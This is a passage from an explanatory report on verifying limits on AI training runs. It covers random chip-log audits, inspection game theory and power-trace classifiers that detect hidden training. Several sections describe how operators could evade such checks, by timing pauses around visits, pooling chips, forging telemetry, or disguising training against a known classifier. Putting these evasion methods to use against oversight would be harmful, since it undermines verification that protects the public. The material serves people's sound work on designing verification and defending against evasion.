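The chance that all s inspections in a period miss the run is (1 − q)<sup>s</sup>. The run lasts for T/T<sub>m</sub> periods, so the chance of missing it in all of them is (1 − q)<sup>sT/T<sub>m</sub></sup>. Requiring this to be at most 1 − p and taking logarithms gives (sT/T<sub>m</sub>) × ln(1 − q) ≤ ln(1 − p). Since ln(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and multiplying by T<sub>m</sub>/T gives Equation 1.

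This is the formula for random audits with an imperfect check, except that the share of chips in the run replaces L/N and the chance that a chip holds a snapshot replaces the window detection rate d. Hashes from earlier periods stay on the chip, so the chance of finding one in later periods is higher than the formula gives.

The derivation in Appendix B of the paper has a misprint. The appendix defines p<sub>n</sub> as the chance that one period's inspections all miss the run, and gives the overall chance of detection as p = (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>⌈T/T<sub>m</sub>⌉</sup>, where the brackets mean rounding up. The correct formula is p = 1 − p<sub>n</sub><sup>⌈T/T<sub>m</sub>⌉</sup>. If each period's inspections have a 50% chance of missing the run and the run lasts three periods, the printed formula gives a detection chance of 12.5%, and the correct one gives 87.5%. The next line of the appendix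 uses the correct form, so the error does not affect Equation 1.

### Checking two of the published figures

Shavit lists how many inspections a year are needed for a 90% chance of detecting several training runs, given different stocks of chips. These numbers are for H100 chips running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, with 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. Detecting GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, requires 243 inspections a year if the operator owns 1,000 chips. Detecting Chinchilla-280B, a hypothetical larger version of Chinchilla that would take 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, requires 771 if the operator owns 100,000.

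The caption gives T as 30 days, but the figures can be reproduced only if the run lasts 365 days and the monitoring period is 30 days. The 30 days in the caption is evidently meant to be T<sub>m</sub>. Another column lists how many H100s would complete each run in a year, which is consistent with a T of 365 days.

| Run and stock | Published figure | Recalculated with T = 365, T<sub>m</sub> = 30 | Recalculated with T = 30, T<sub>m</sub> = 30 |
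|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1,000 chips | 243 | 243 | about 229 |
| Chinchilla-280B, 100,000 chips | 771 | 771 | about 758 |

For GPT-3, H/a is 3,634 chip-days, so a year-long run needs about ten chips, or 0.996% of the stock. A chip has a 95% chance of saving a snapshot in 30 days, so q is 0.946%. A 90% chance of detecting the run therefore takes ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00946) = 242.2 samples, which rounds up to 243. Sampling chip-days with a perfect check would take 231 samples, and the extra 12 make up for chips that saved no snapshot.

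An operator with 1,000 chips would therefore have to submit almost a quarter of them for inspection each year to rule out a run as small as GPT-3. An operator with 100,000 chips would have to submit less than 1% to rule out a run the size of Chinchilla-280B. The method suits large runs, and frontier runs have become much larger since 2023. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 50 times the estimate for Chinchilla-280B.

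Taking snapshots less often can reduce interruptions to training, but it requires the verifier to inspect more chips. With 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 100,000 chips would produce 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. Shavit warns that snapshots may waste a lot of chip time if all the synchronized chips have to wait while one of them saves its weights. Taking them a tenth as often would space them 86 seconds apart, but only 26% of chips would then save at least one snapshot within 30 days, so the verifier would have to inspect nearly four times as many.

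### Stretching a run or spreading it out

An operator might hope to escape by using few chips for a long time, since a random inspection is then less likely to reach any of them. Appendix C of the paper tests this. If the operator makes a run k times as long and uses 1/k as many chips, each inspection has 1/k of the chance of finding a chip from the run, but the verifier carries out k times as many inspections before the run ends. For chips that always hold a snapshot, and with s now counting the inspections during the original run, the chance of detection is:

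P(detection) = 1 − (1 − H/(aTCk))<sup>ks</sup>

The two effects nearly cancel out. Shavit calculates that if a run has a 90% chance of detection, making it up to 100 times as long lowers that chance by less than 5% in every case. In the case least favorable to the verifier, the original run uses a fifth of the operator's chips, and making it 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection from 90% to about 87%. A 30-day run would then take more than eight years, while Epoch AI expects training times to level off at about nine months.

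Spreading the run over more chips does not help the operator either. Each chip works on the run for less time and may save no snapshot, but the total number of chip-days stays the same, and so does the expected number of snapshots. When the run uses few chips, many of them save several snapshots, although the inspector needs only one. When the run uses more chips, the same number of snapshots is spread over more of them, so a random inspection is more likely to find one. Shavit proves that using more chips never lowers the chance of detection. The printed proof omits a logarithm from one derivative, but the result holds because the corrected derivative is also never negative.

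With a million chips in stock and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, Shavit's formulas imply that the verifier needs to inspect 11 chips in each 30-day period for a 95% chance of detecting the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run if it occupies all million chips for 2.9 days. The number rises to 31 if the run occupies 100,000 chips for 29 days, assuming it falls within one period, and to 33 if it occupies about 7,900 chips for a whole year.

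The fastest run is thus the easiest to catch from chip logs, although it was the hardest to catch with whole-site audits. The inspector reads a chip's whole log, which may still contain evidence of the run weeks after it ended. A verifier who instead sampled only one moment of a chip's activity would need the same number of samples in all three cases. The slowest run is the hardest to catch from the logs, but it increases the verifier's work only slightly and makes the operator wait a year for the model.

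### Runs that cross a threshold

If a rule bans training runs above a certain size, a prohibited run looks the same as a permitted one until it crosses the threshold. Before then, the operator could still stop and comply, so a snapshot from that period can't prove a violation. If the run goes only slightly over the limit, a random snapshot is unlikely to fall after it crosses the threshold.

Shavit deals with this by promising to detect only runs of at least twice the threshold. If the threshold is H, a run of size 2H includes a second stretch of H operations, and every snapshot from that stretch comes from a model already over the limit. Equation 1 applies to this stretch. To guarantee detection of runs of size H, the rule could set the threshold at H/2. Shavit also argues that missing a smaller violation may matter little, because a model's error falls at best with the logarithm of its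 training compute.

Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the verifier takes 377 random one-chip samples a year from a stock of a million chips. A run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations has a 95% chance of leaving incriminating evidence in at least one sample. The chance falls to 78% for a run of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 26% for one of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. These figures assume that a sample reveals how much training the model had already received, which is possible with a snapshot and a valid transcript but not with five minutes of power readings.

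An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, so that each might be below the threshold. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short starting number, so that the verifier can later confirm that the run began from scratch. The rule would need some provision for companies that legitimately continue training an existing model.

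To stop a run before it crosses the threshold, the verifier would have to act on a lower one. Shavit suggests setting the target at a fraction of H and inspecting chips on a rolling basis. This requires more inspections, since there is less training to find. It also means investigating runs that might have stopped within the limit.

### Operators who pool their chips

Several operators could each contribute some of their chips to a shared run. Suppose ten operators with a million chips each divide the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run equally. Each operator's share then fills only 0.079% of its yearly chip-days. A verifier who takes 377 samples from one of them has a 26% chance of finding the run, compared with 95% if that operator did the whole run alone.

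Shavit considers this especially relevant to international agreements, because a government could make several companies take part. The proposed answer is to treat all operators as one, with a single stock of chips. In this example, the ten operators own ten million chips in total, and the verifier needs 3,778 samples, or about 378 from each. That is almost the same number needed to catch one operator acting alone. Pooling therefore gives the operators little protection if the verifier audits all of them at the same rate. It helps them if some go unaudited, or if the verifier exempts small operators because none of them could complete a prohibited run alone. An operator with 5,000 chips could not reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a year at the speed assumed here, but twenty such operators together could in a month.

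Shavit estimates that a worldwide verifier would need 232,000 chip inspections a year for a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This assumes a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the verifier would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. With the same stock, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would require about a tenth as many inspectors. These numbers rise in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

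Counting the world's chips as one stock also requires knowing where they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a proposed agreement that would aim to locate all but trivially small clusters and check that monitored chips do only permitted work. The verifier can never sample chips that are missing from the directory. In 2023, Shavit noted that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the required security features. Some chips, such as those used for climate modeling, would also need exemptions until firmware could reliably distinguish that work from training. The detection probability applies only to the chips the scheme covers.

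### What researchers have built since

Researchers have tested the training transcript more directly than any other part of the scheme. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to check that a transcript is genuine. One requires the operator to commit in advance to the random numbers that the training will use. Another helps reveal whether a given piece of data was part of the training, because a model temporarily fits data it has just seen unusually well. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide range of forgeries, including every attack known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained. A government might still devise new attacks that the experiments did not cover.

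The logging firmware does not appear to exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's activity counters. The researchers instead sent puzzles to real chips at random times and timed the answers. A chip tends to answer late if it is busy with other work or its memory is full. These tests can indicate that a chip is in use, but not that it is training a model, and the researchers present them as rough indicators rather than proof. The tests could not replace the weight snapshots in Shavit's scheme.

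Inspecting randomly chosen chips is closer to existing practice. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, though they expect chips already in use to be difficult to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a version for enforcing US export controls. The government would draw serial numbers from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a place such as a nearby US embassy. The registry is only a proposal, and Avellar and Grunewald class the return requests as a novel method. The requests are meant to confirm where chips are, but inspectors could also read a log from the returned chips if there were one.

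The inspections need not disrupt a data center much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, a stock of a million chips would lose about 4,500 a year to faults. The slowest version of the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run would require about 400 inspections a year in the same stock.

Confirming that an inspected chip is the right one may be harder. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The scheme allegedly included showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, for stronger proof, using the powered-on chip's built-in cryptographic key to verify its identity. Developers have built a prototype for the H100 that estimates a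 chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server, and Nvidia is working on its own version. These location estimates could help keep a chip directory accurate, but they would not show what the chips are computing.

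## Game models of when to inspect

The sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that the timing of a run is unrelated to the timing of the audits, which fails if the operator knows the schedule. Suppose inspectors visit a data center on the first day of every month. Twelve evenly spaced audits a year should have a 99% chance of catching a continuous 30-day run, but an operator who pauses training on those days will pass every audit.

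Moving the visits to another day helps only until the operator learns the new date. Game theory models the choices of both sides and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side would want to change on its own. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a simple example. An operator who violates a rule gains 2 if the verifier doesn't inspect and loses 1 if it does, while an operator who complies gets 0. The verifier gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one, and loses 1 by inspecting an operator who has complied.

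No fixed plan is stable in this game. If the verifier always inspects, the operator complies, and the verifier would rather save the effort. If it never inspects, the operator violates, and the verifier would rather inspect. Both sides therefore have to randomize. The verifier inspects two-thirds of the time, which makes violating worth the same as complying (2/3 × −1 + 1/3 × 2 = 0), and the operator violates a quarter of the time. A probability calculation gives the chance that a schedule catches a particular run, and a game also predicts which run the operator would choose in response.

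### A few visits over many periods

In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied a version of this problem for arms control. The verifier can make n visits over N periods. The operator wants to violate the agreement once and can count the visits, so it always knows how many are left. A visit always catches a violation in the same period but can't catch one in any other period.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one visit. Suppose the operator gains 1 if a violation goes undetected and loses 1 if the verifier catches it. The table gives the operator's gain for each combination of choices in period 1.

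| | Operator waits | Operator violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier visits now | 1 | −1 |
| Verifier saves the visit | 0 | 1 |

If the operator waits and the verifier visits, no visits remain, and the operator can safely violate in period 2. If the verifier saves the visit instead, the operator knows that it is coming and complies.

Let p be the chance that the verifier visits in period 1. Waiting earns the operator p on average, and violating at once earns (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. These are equal when p is one-third, which gives the operator an expected gain of one-third. At any other value of p, one of the two choices would earn the operator more than that. A verifier who always came in the same period would give the operator a gain of 1, so visiting in period 1 with probability one-third removes two-thirds of that gain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the same solution,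 although one payoff in the printed example has the wrong sign.

For the general case, let b be the penalty for a detected violation, as a multiple of the gain from an undetected one, and define:

s(N, n) = C(N, 0)b<sup>n</sup> + C(N, 1)b<sup>n−1</sup> + … + C(N, n)

The solution is then:

Operator's expected gain = C(N − 1, n) / s(N, n)

Chance of a visit in the current period = s(N − 1, n − 1) / s(N, n)

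After each period, the verifier uses the number of periods and visits left to recalculate the chance of a visit. With three visits in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain from a successful violation, the operator can expect 55% of that gain. With six visits, this falls to 18%.

The penalty also changes when the visits should take place. With three visits in twelve months and no penalty, the chance of a visit in the first month is 25%. If the penalty equals the gain, the chance falls to 22%. The verifier benefits from holding visits back because only the remaining visits can deter the operator.

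### Runs that last several periods

A training run can span more than one period. In von Stengel's extension of the game, the operator can violate repeatedly, and each successful violation can have a different value. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft, which completes a bomb, is worth the most. The last stage of a training run could likewise be worth the most, since a half-trained model may be worth little.

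Suppose a run needs three months out of twelve, has value only when complete, and carries no penalty if detected. With three visits, the formula gives the operator a 38% chance of finishing undetected. The hypergeometric formula for random audits gives the same figure, C(9, 3)/C(12, 3). An operator who watches every visit and adapts does no better here than one who fixes the dates in advance, provided the verifier is equally likely to visit any set of three months. Counting visits helps the operator only when detection carries a penalty, because the operator can then avoid it by holding off while visits remain.

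Von Stengel also shows that the verifier's best strategy depends only on the numbers of periods and visits left, so the verifier does not need to know whether the operator has already violated the rule in an unvisited period. This holds only if the penalty in each period is proportional to the value of that period. If every month of training carried the same penalty but the last month was worth far more, the best probability of a visit would depend on how far the run had progressed, which the verifier cannot see.

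### Publishing the odds

The verifier can do better by announcing the probability of a visit in each period and proving that a random device makes the decision. The game theorist Michael Maschler first analyzed this approach, and von Stengel extends it to repeated violations. The announced probabilities are the same as before, but the operator now complies as long as any visits remain. At those probabilities, violating and complying are worth the same to the operator, and the verifier could make complying the better choice by raising them very slightly. This approach requires a binding commitment, because the verifier would otherwise have no reason to visit an operator who was certain to comply.

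The commitment is valuable because catching a violation also means the agreement has failed. If a detected violation is half as bad for the verifier as an undetected one, the verifier's expected loss in the two-period game is two-thirds without commitment and one-third with it.

Even then, the operator violates as soon as the visits run out. If an agreement allows three live inspections a year, the operator can violate after the third without risking another that year. As a possible extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number, and use a public random device. If a weekly draw with constant odds decided whether inspectors came, the operator could not use past visits to predict future ones.

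Such a schedule can produce long gaps by chance, and an operator may take a gap as a sign that the inspector is weak. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Suppose a working inspector audits in half of all months and a constrained one in a tenth, and that the firm initially sees a 20% chance that its inspector is constrained. After three months without an audit, that chance rises to 59%, and the firm's estimate of the chance of an audit next month falls from 42% to 26%. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough period without audits leads the firm to violate even though a working inspector is trying as hard as possible.

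Guaranteeing one visit every quarter would prevent long gaps between visits, but once the visit was over, the operator would be safe from inspection for the rest of the quarter. The verifier could avoid both problems by guaranteeing a minimum number of visits and adding more at random.

### When late detection is worth less

In Dresher's game, the outcome is whether the operator gets caught. In a second family of models, the outcome is how long detection takes. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, applies this approach to nuclear sites. An annual stocktaking is certain to reveal missing material, and the verifier can add one or two interim visits. The operator starts the illegal activity when it expects the delay before detection to be longest.

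Suppose that a single interim visit takes place after t months and detects an ongoing violation with probability d. An operator who starts on the first day waits dt + 12(1 − d) months on average for detection. One who starts just after the visit waits 12 − t months, until the stocktaking. The verifier minimizes the longer of these delays by making them equal, which gives t = 12d/(1 + d) and an expected delay of 12/(1 + d) months. A visit that always detects a violation should therefore come after six months, and one that detects it half of the time should come after four, because an operator who starts on the first day may escape detection. With two visits, the expected delay is 12/(1 + 2d) months.

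| Interim visits | Operator sees visits, perfect check | Operator sees visits, check works half the time | Operator does not see visits, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 8 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months | 2.6 months |

Two visits with a check that works half the time achieve the same delay as one visit with a perfect check. Avenhaus and Krieger find the same trade-off for a store of 100 sealed fuel casks, where the operator breaks one seal. Checking 78 seals on one visit gives the same expected delay, just under seven months, as checking 39 on each of two visits. The choice between them depends on the fixed cost of a visit, so in these models no single number of interim visits is right for every site. The verifier first decides how long a delay is acceptable, then finds the cheapest combination of visits and checks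 that achieves it.

The last column shows the value of hiding the visits. An operator who does not know whether a visit has happened cannot wait for it to pass, and the verifier can exploit this by choosing the date at random. With one visit, the expected delay falls by about a quarter.

Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that if the operator does see the visits, the verifier can announce the dates in advance without losing anything. This is because stolen nuclear material stays missing, so any later visit can reveal the theft, and pausing for a day would not help the thief. The case against a fixed calendar still holds in Dresher's game, where a violation is visible only while it is happening. A live visit to a data center is closer to Dresher's game, because chips that were training yesterday can be serving users today.

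Random dates matter again if detection is useful only before a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) models inspections with such a deadline, called the critical time. In a small example from Avenhaus and Krieger, the verifier can visit once, on any of three dates, and must catch the violation at the first date after it starts. The best plan is to choose each date with probability one-third. The operator then has a two-thirds chance of escaping timely detection, so the visit deters a violation only if the penalty is more than twice the gain.

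Most of these calculations ignore false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that inspectors at a nuclear storage site can clear up a false alarm immediately, for example by finding an item that staff had misplaced. They also cite earlier work, including *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005), to argue that the best dates and the expected delays depend only weakly on the false-alarm rate. False alarms could be more burdensome at a data center, where clearing a flagged window may mean re-running the recorded work. *Timely inspection and deterrence* does include false alarms and treats them as harmful to both sides.

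### Random visits to nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors have moved from fixed schedules towards random ones. When Avenhaus and Krieger wrote, inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, attended a stocktaking and carried out three routine inspections each year at every German store of spent fuel. The IAEA had proposed replacing its routine inspections with random interim ones. Each store would have at least a 20% chance of being selected in a year, and its operator would get 24 hours' notice.

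For Germany's 16 stores, this meant four random inspections a year. If all four went to different stores, each store would have a 25% chance of being inspected. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate a chance of about 21% if a store can be inspected more than once. They note that the IAEA and Euratom gave no justification for the 20% figure.

A day's notice would give a dishonest operator time to hide evidence, but the IAEA planned to use short-notice inspections only where surveillance equipment covered the period between the notice and the inspectors' arrival. Inspectors would then review the recordings for undeclared activity. A verifier could do the same at a data center with a power meter that kept recording during the notice period. The operator could still stop a training run, but the recording would show the power draw changing just after the notice.

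The IAEA's random visits supplement an annual stocktaking that can reveal missing material regardless of when it disappeared. Data centers have no equivalent unless they keep records of past activity. Without such records, a 20% chance of one live visit a year would provide very little protection, because even if the visit took place, it would have only an 8.2% chance of falling during a 30-day run.

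### PowerAlert: random checks on a computer

Computer security researchers have also studied random checks, against intruders who can hide within seconds. *POWERALERT* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) describes a small external device that checks whether an intruder has altered a computer's operating system. At random times, the device sends the computer a new program that reads part of its memory and returns a fingerprint of it. While the program runs, the device measures the current drawn by the processor, which reveals any extra work done to fake the answer.

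The intruder can avoid detection by temporarily restoring the original memory. Fawaz and colleagues prove that if the gaps between checks are independent draws from the same distribution, the intruder's best response is to hide at regular intervals. The intruder can see past checks but can't use them to predict when the next one is due.

The simulation covered ten days of this contest. The device checked every one to three minutes on average, and the intruder hid once every 30 seconds to five minutes. More frequent checks raised the chance of detection. The intruder could lower that chance by hiding for longer at a time, but in some cases this left it inactive for up to 70% of the time. When checks were infrequent, the intruder could stay active for longer at fairly low risk.

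The paper shows detection probabilities only in graphs, but its inputs allow a rough calculation for an intruder who never hides. Each check covers 2,331 bytes out of 200 megabytes, so it has about a one in 90,000 chance of reading a particular altered byte. At one check a minute, the device makes 14,400 checks in ten days and has about a 15% chance of finding that byte. At one check every three minutes, the chance is about 5%. Tripling the rate of checking nearly triples the chance of detection, which matches the formula for random audits when the chance is small.

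Hiding would be harder for an operator that has to finish a training run than for an intruder. An intruder who is inactive 70% of the time may still achieve its aim, but a 30-day run that paused 70% of the time would take 100 days. Random audits catch scattered training as often as continuous training, so pausing lowers the operator's chance of detection only if the pauses coincide with audits.

### Which results carry over to stored records

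If the operator commits to its stored records before the verifier draws a sample of them to audit, the operator can't evade detection by counting visits, waiting for the quota to run out or pausing at the right moment. The verifier also no longer needs to hold visits back, as Dresher's solution requires.

Stored records also make the data center more like a nuclear store, because a later audit can still find evidence of a finished run. The verifier can therefore publish the dates on which it will review the records, as long as it keeps its choice of windows secret until the records can no longer be changed.

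Live methods remain necessary where nothing is stored, or where the verifier wants to stop a run before it finishes. Their results depend on what the operator can observe. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes site visits, which the operator can observe, from remote surveillance, which it may not be able to. A device that captured random samples of internal network traffic without revealing when it did so would belong to the second group. The operator could not time its activity around the captures, so the verifier would keep the advantage of unobserved inspection. The verifier would lose that advantage if the device slowed the network or turned on an indicator light whenever it captured traffic.

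### How much detection is enough to deter

The 95% target used in the earlier calculations is a convention. If the aim is to deter a prohibited run, the necessary chance of detection depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose. Let G be the value of an undetected run, F the penalty for a detected one, and P the overall detection probability. If detection also deprives the operator of the model, attempting the run is worth (1 − P)G − PF on average. This is negative when:

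P > G/(G + F)

Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the same threshold in their equilibrium for a general inspection game. They divide this threshold by the chance that an inspection recognizes a violation, which gives how often the verifier has to inspect.

If the verifier finds the run only after it has finished, the operator may keep the model or may already have benefited from it. The attempt is then worth G − PF, so deterrence requires P > G/F. The table shows both thresholds and how many random five-minute audits a year are needed to reach them for a 30-day run, assuming a perfect check.

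| Penalty compared with value of run | Detection needed if operator loses the model | Audits | Detection needed if operator keeps the model | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 19 | impossible | none sufficient |
| Equal | 50% | 9 | 100% | nearly the whole record |
| Twice | 33% | 5 | 50% | 9 |
| Four times | 20% | 3 | 25% | 4 |
| Nine times | 10% | 2 | 11% | 2 |

Late detection matters most when penalties are modest. If the penalty is nine times the value of the run, it makes little difference whether the operator keeps the model. If the operator can keep the model and the penalty is less than the model's value, no number of retrospective audits will deter the run. The verifier would then need either live checks or a way to make the operator delete the model.

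By this standard, a 95% chance of detection is enough to deter an operator whose penalty is about a nineteenth of the value of the run, if the operator also loses the model when caught. An agreement with strong penalties could deter operators with far fewer than 35 audits. But this depends on the operator's own view of G, F and P. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a model might put G far above any penalty that other countries could impose, while a company that could lose its license might put the penalty far above G. Avenhaus and Krieger minimize the time to detection instead because, they note, practitioners had not estimated these values even in nuclear safeguards. A high target for the chance of detection leaves a margin for operators who value the run more than the verifier expects.

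Heavier penalties may also lead the verifier to inspect less. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite an argument by the political scientist George Tsebelis that a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law, but not how often people break it. In the simple game at the start of this section, doubling the operator's loss from 1 to 2 lowers the equilibrium inspection rate from two-thirds to one-half. This cancels the effect of the heavier penalty, and the operator still violates a quarter of the time. An agreement that fixes the audit rate in advance prevents the drop in inspections, so a heavier penalty deters more.

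## Hardware experiments on recognizing training in a single window

Researchers have measured on real chips how often a check recognizes a window that contains training. This window detection rate is close to 100% when the operator does not hide the training. It fell to about 43% when a classifier trained on other disguises was tested on the hardest one. All of these experiments used a single chip or a single server, so they are better evidence about one machine than about a whole data center.

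### The marks that training leaves

Each training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out the changes to the weights, and an optimizer update that applies them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference needs only forward passes, so signs of the other two phases point to training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the processor has less to do and power draw dips. The dip repeats at every step, creating a regular pattern in the readings. Memory use is another clue, because training has to store the calculated changes as well as the weights.

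A check for training has to use how the readings change over time, because averages over a window are not enough to distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) measured the ratio of calculations to data moved in 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training. Prefill, the stage of inference in which a language model reads its prompt, could match training almost exactly.

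### Turning a window into a verdict

Software first reduces each window to a list of numbers called features, such as how much the power draw varies and how strongly it repeats. A classifier then converts the features into a score. Both research teams used a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree classifies the window through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and the score reflects the share of trees that classify it as training. The window counts as training if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more training but causes more false alarms.

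The researchers build the trees from example windows whose contents they know, then test the forest on other windows. Both teams classify windows in two stages, first separating AI work from everything else and then separating training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari leave absolute levels of power and memory use out of the second stage. This keeps the forest from relying on levels specific to one chip, and an operator gains nothing in that stage by matching the levels typical of inference.

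### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Collecting these readings once a second did not measurably slow the work and revealed nothing about the model or its data. The experiments covered nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, and 1,404 runs totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to hide what the chip was doing.

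With 30-second windows, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows, at 98.15%. These tests never split one run's windows between the example data and the test data, but the example data could still include other runs of the same kind. When the researchers left every run of one ordinary workload out of the example data and tested the forest on that workload, the average accuracy was 97.6%.

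The results also carried over to new chips. A random forest trained on data from eight chip models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever one was left out, but a forest trained on one consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-center chips. A verifier therefore needs examples from a range of chips, but may not need any from the site under audit.

The false-alarm rate of 3.06% per window would be a problem in practice. Over 35 audits of a year without any training, it gives a 66% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 30% at the 1% rate used earlier.

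An operator could also forge these readings or, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay readings from permitted work while a hidden job runs. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware prevents this. They would also sign the readings so that nobody could replace them on the way to the verifier.

### Disguises the classifier has not met before

Rahman and Tajdari tested the forest over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises for training, then rebuilt the forest with examples of them. The disguises eventually fell into 20 families. A forest built only from ordinary work flagged none of the training in one family and only 6% in another. Once the example data included a family, the forest flagged 100% of the training in it.

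An operator could invent a disguise that the verifier has no examples of. To imitate this, the researchers left one family out of the example data, built the forest from the ordinary work and the remaining families, and tested it on the missing one. They repeated this for all 20 families. The average detection rate was 92.2%, and 15 families were above 90%. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the average for this test as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy across all runs.)

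The lowest result was 42.6%, for one of two families that the researchers designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the forest. The other reached 87.4%. Before the final rebuild, such disguises had gone undetected up to 94% of the time. A verifier should therefore keep its classifier secret and assume that detection will fall if the operator obtains a copy.

Training spread over several chips was harder to hide. The forest detected at least 99.6% of it in each of the four families that used more than one chip, even when that family was left out of the example data. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic between chips, which differs in training and inference. This is encouraging for a verifier because prohibited runs would use thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight.

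Some disguises increased power use outside the chip, which the chip's own sensors did not record. On a desktop computer, the researchers also measured the power drawn from the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the machine used 68 to 80 watts. Four of the disguises raised this to 180 to 230 watts because they made the main processor work much harder.

### A probe on the power cable

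Gargiulo and Kulp avoided relying on the operator's software by clamping a current probe around the cable that supplies a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second windows of ordinary activity, taking about ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each during inference and three types of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Their decision-forest classifier sorted the windows into training, inference and other activity with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its example data.

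Accuracy was still about 95% with only 1/256 of the readings, because most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. A verifier could therefore use slower and probably cheaper equipment.

The researchers then recorded training under four disguises, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a forest whose training data included examples of the other three. The forest caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. In that disguise, the optimizer update took up only about 1% of the window, so it barely changed features calculated over the full five seconds.

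A second test raised the detection rate for this disguise to at least 98%. It searches for a single brief dip in power with the depth and frequencies typical of an optimizer update, rather than averaging over the window. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold so that it added no false alarms in their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it added some false alarms.

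Such a classifier may also fail on unfamiliar jobs, which is a more serious concern. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested two forests published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from an H200. The forest trained without examples of disguises missed every window of a training run that shared the chip with inference. The forest trained with such examples detected that run, but it also flagged every window of permitted prefill.

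Differences in the recording equipment could explain some of this, but probably not all. The study also built a forest from new recordings that followed the published design and used the same chip and probe as the test. This forest caught 0.6% of the hidden run's windows and again flagged all of the prefill. The test model had 168 million weights, far fewer than the 4 to 21 billion in the original experiment's models. A verifier should therefore either test a classifier on the kinds of work a site runs before relying on its published accuracy, or compare each window with recordings of the work the operator has declared.

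### What the rates mean for the 30-day run

The table puts the measured rates into the formula for random audits with an imperfect check. The target is a 95% chance of catching a 30-day run in a year of records.

| Experiment | Window detection rate | Random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, all runs | 98.9% | 36 |
| Rahman and Tajdari, hardest new disguise | 42.6% | 85 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, hardest new disguise (low end) | 48% | 75 |
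| Gargiulo and Kulp, same disguise with the second test (low end) | 98% | 36 |

The 85 audits are enough only if each has an independent chance of success, and 42.6% is an average over three versions of the disguise. If the forest almost always detected one version but rarely detected another, 85 audits would probably miss a run that used the second.

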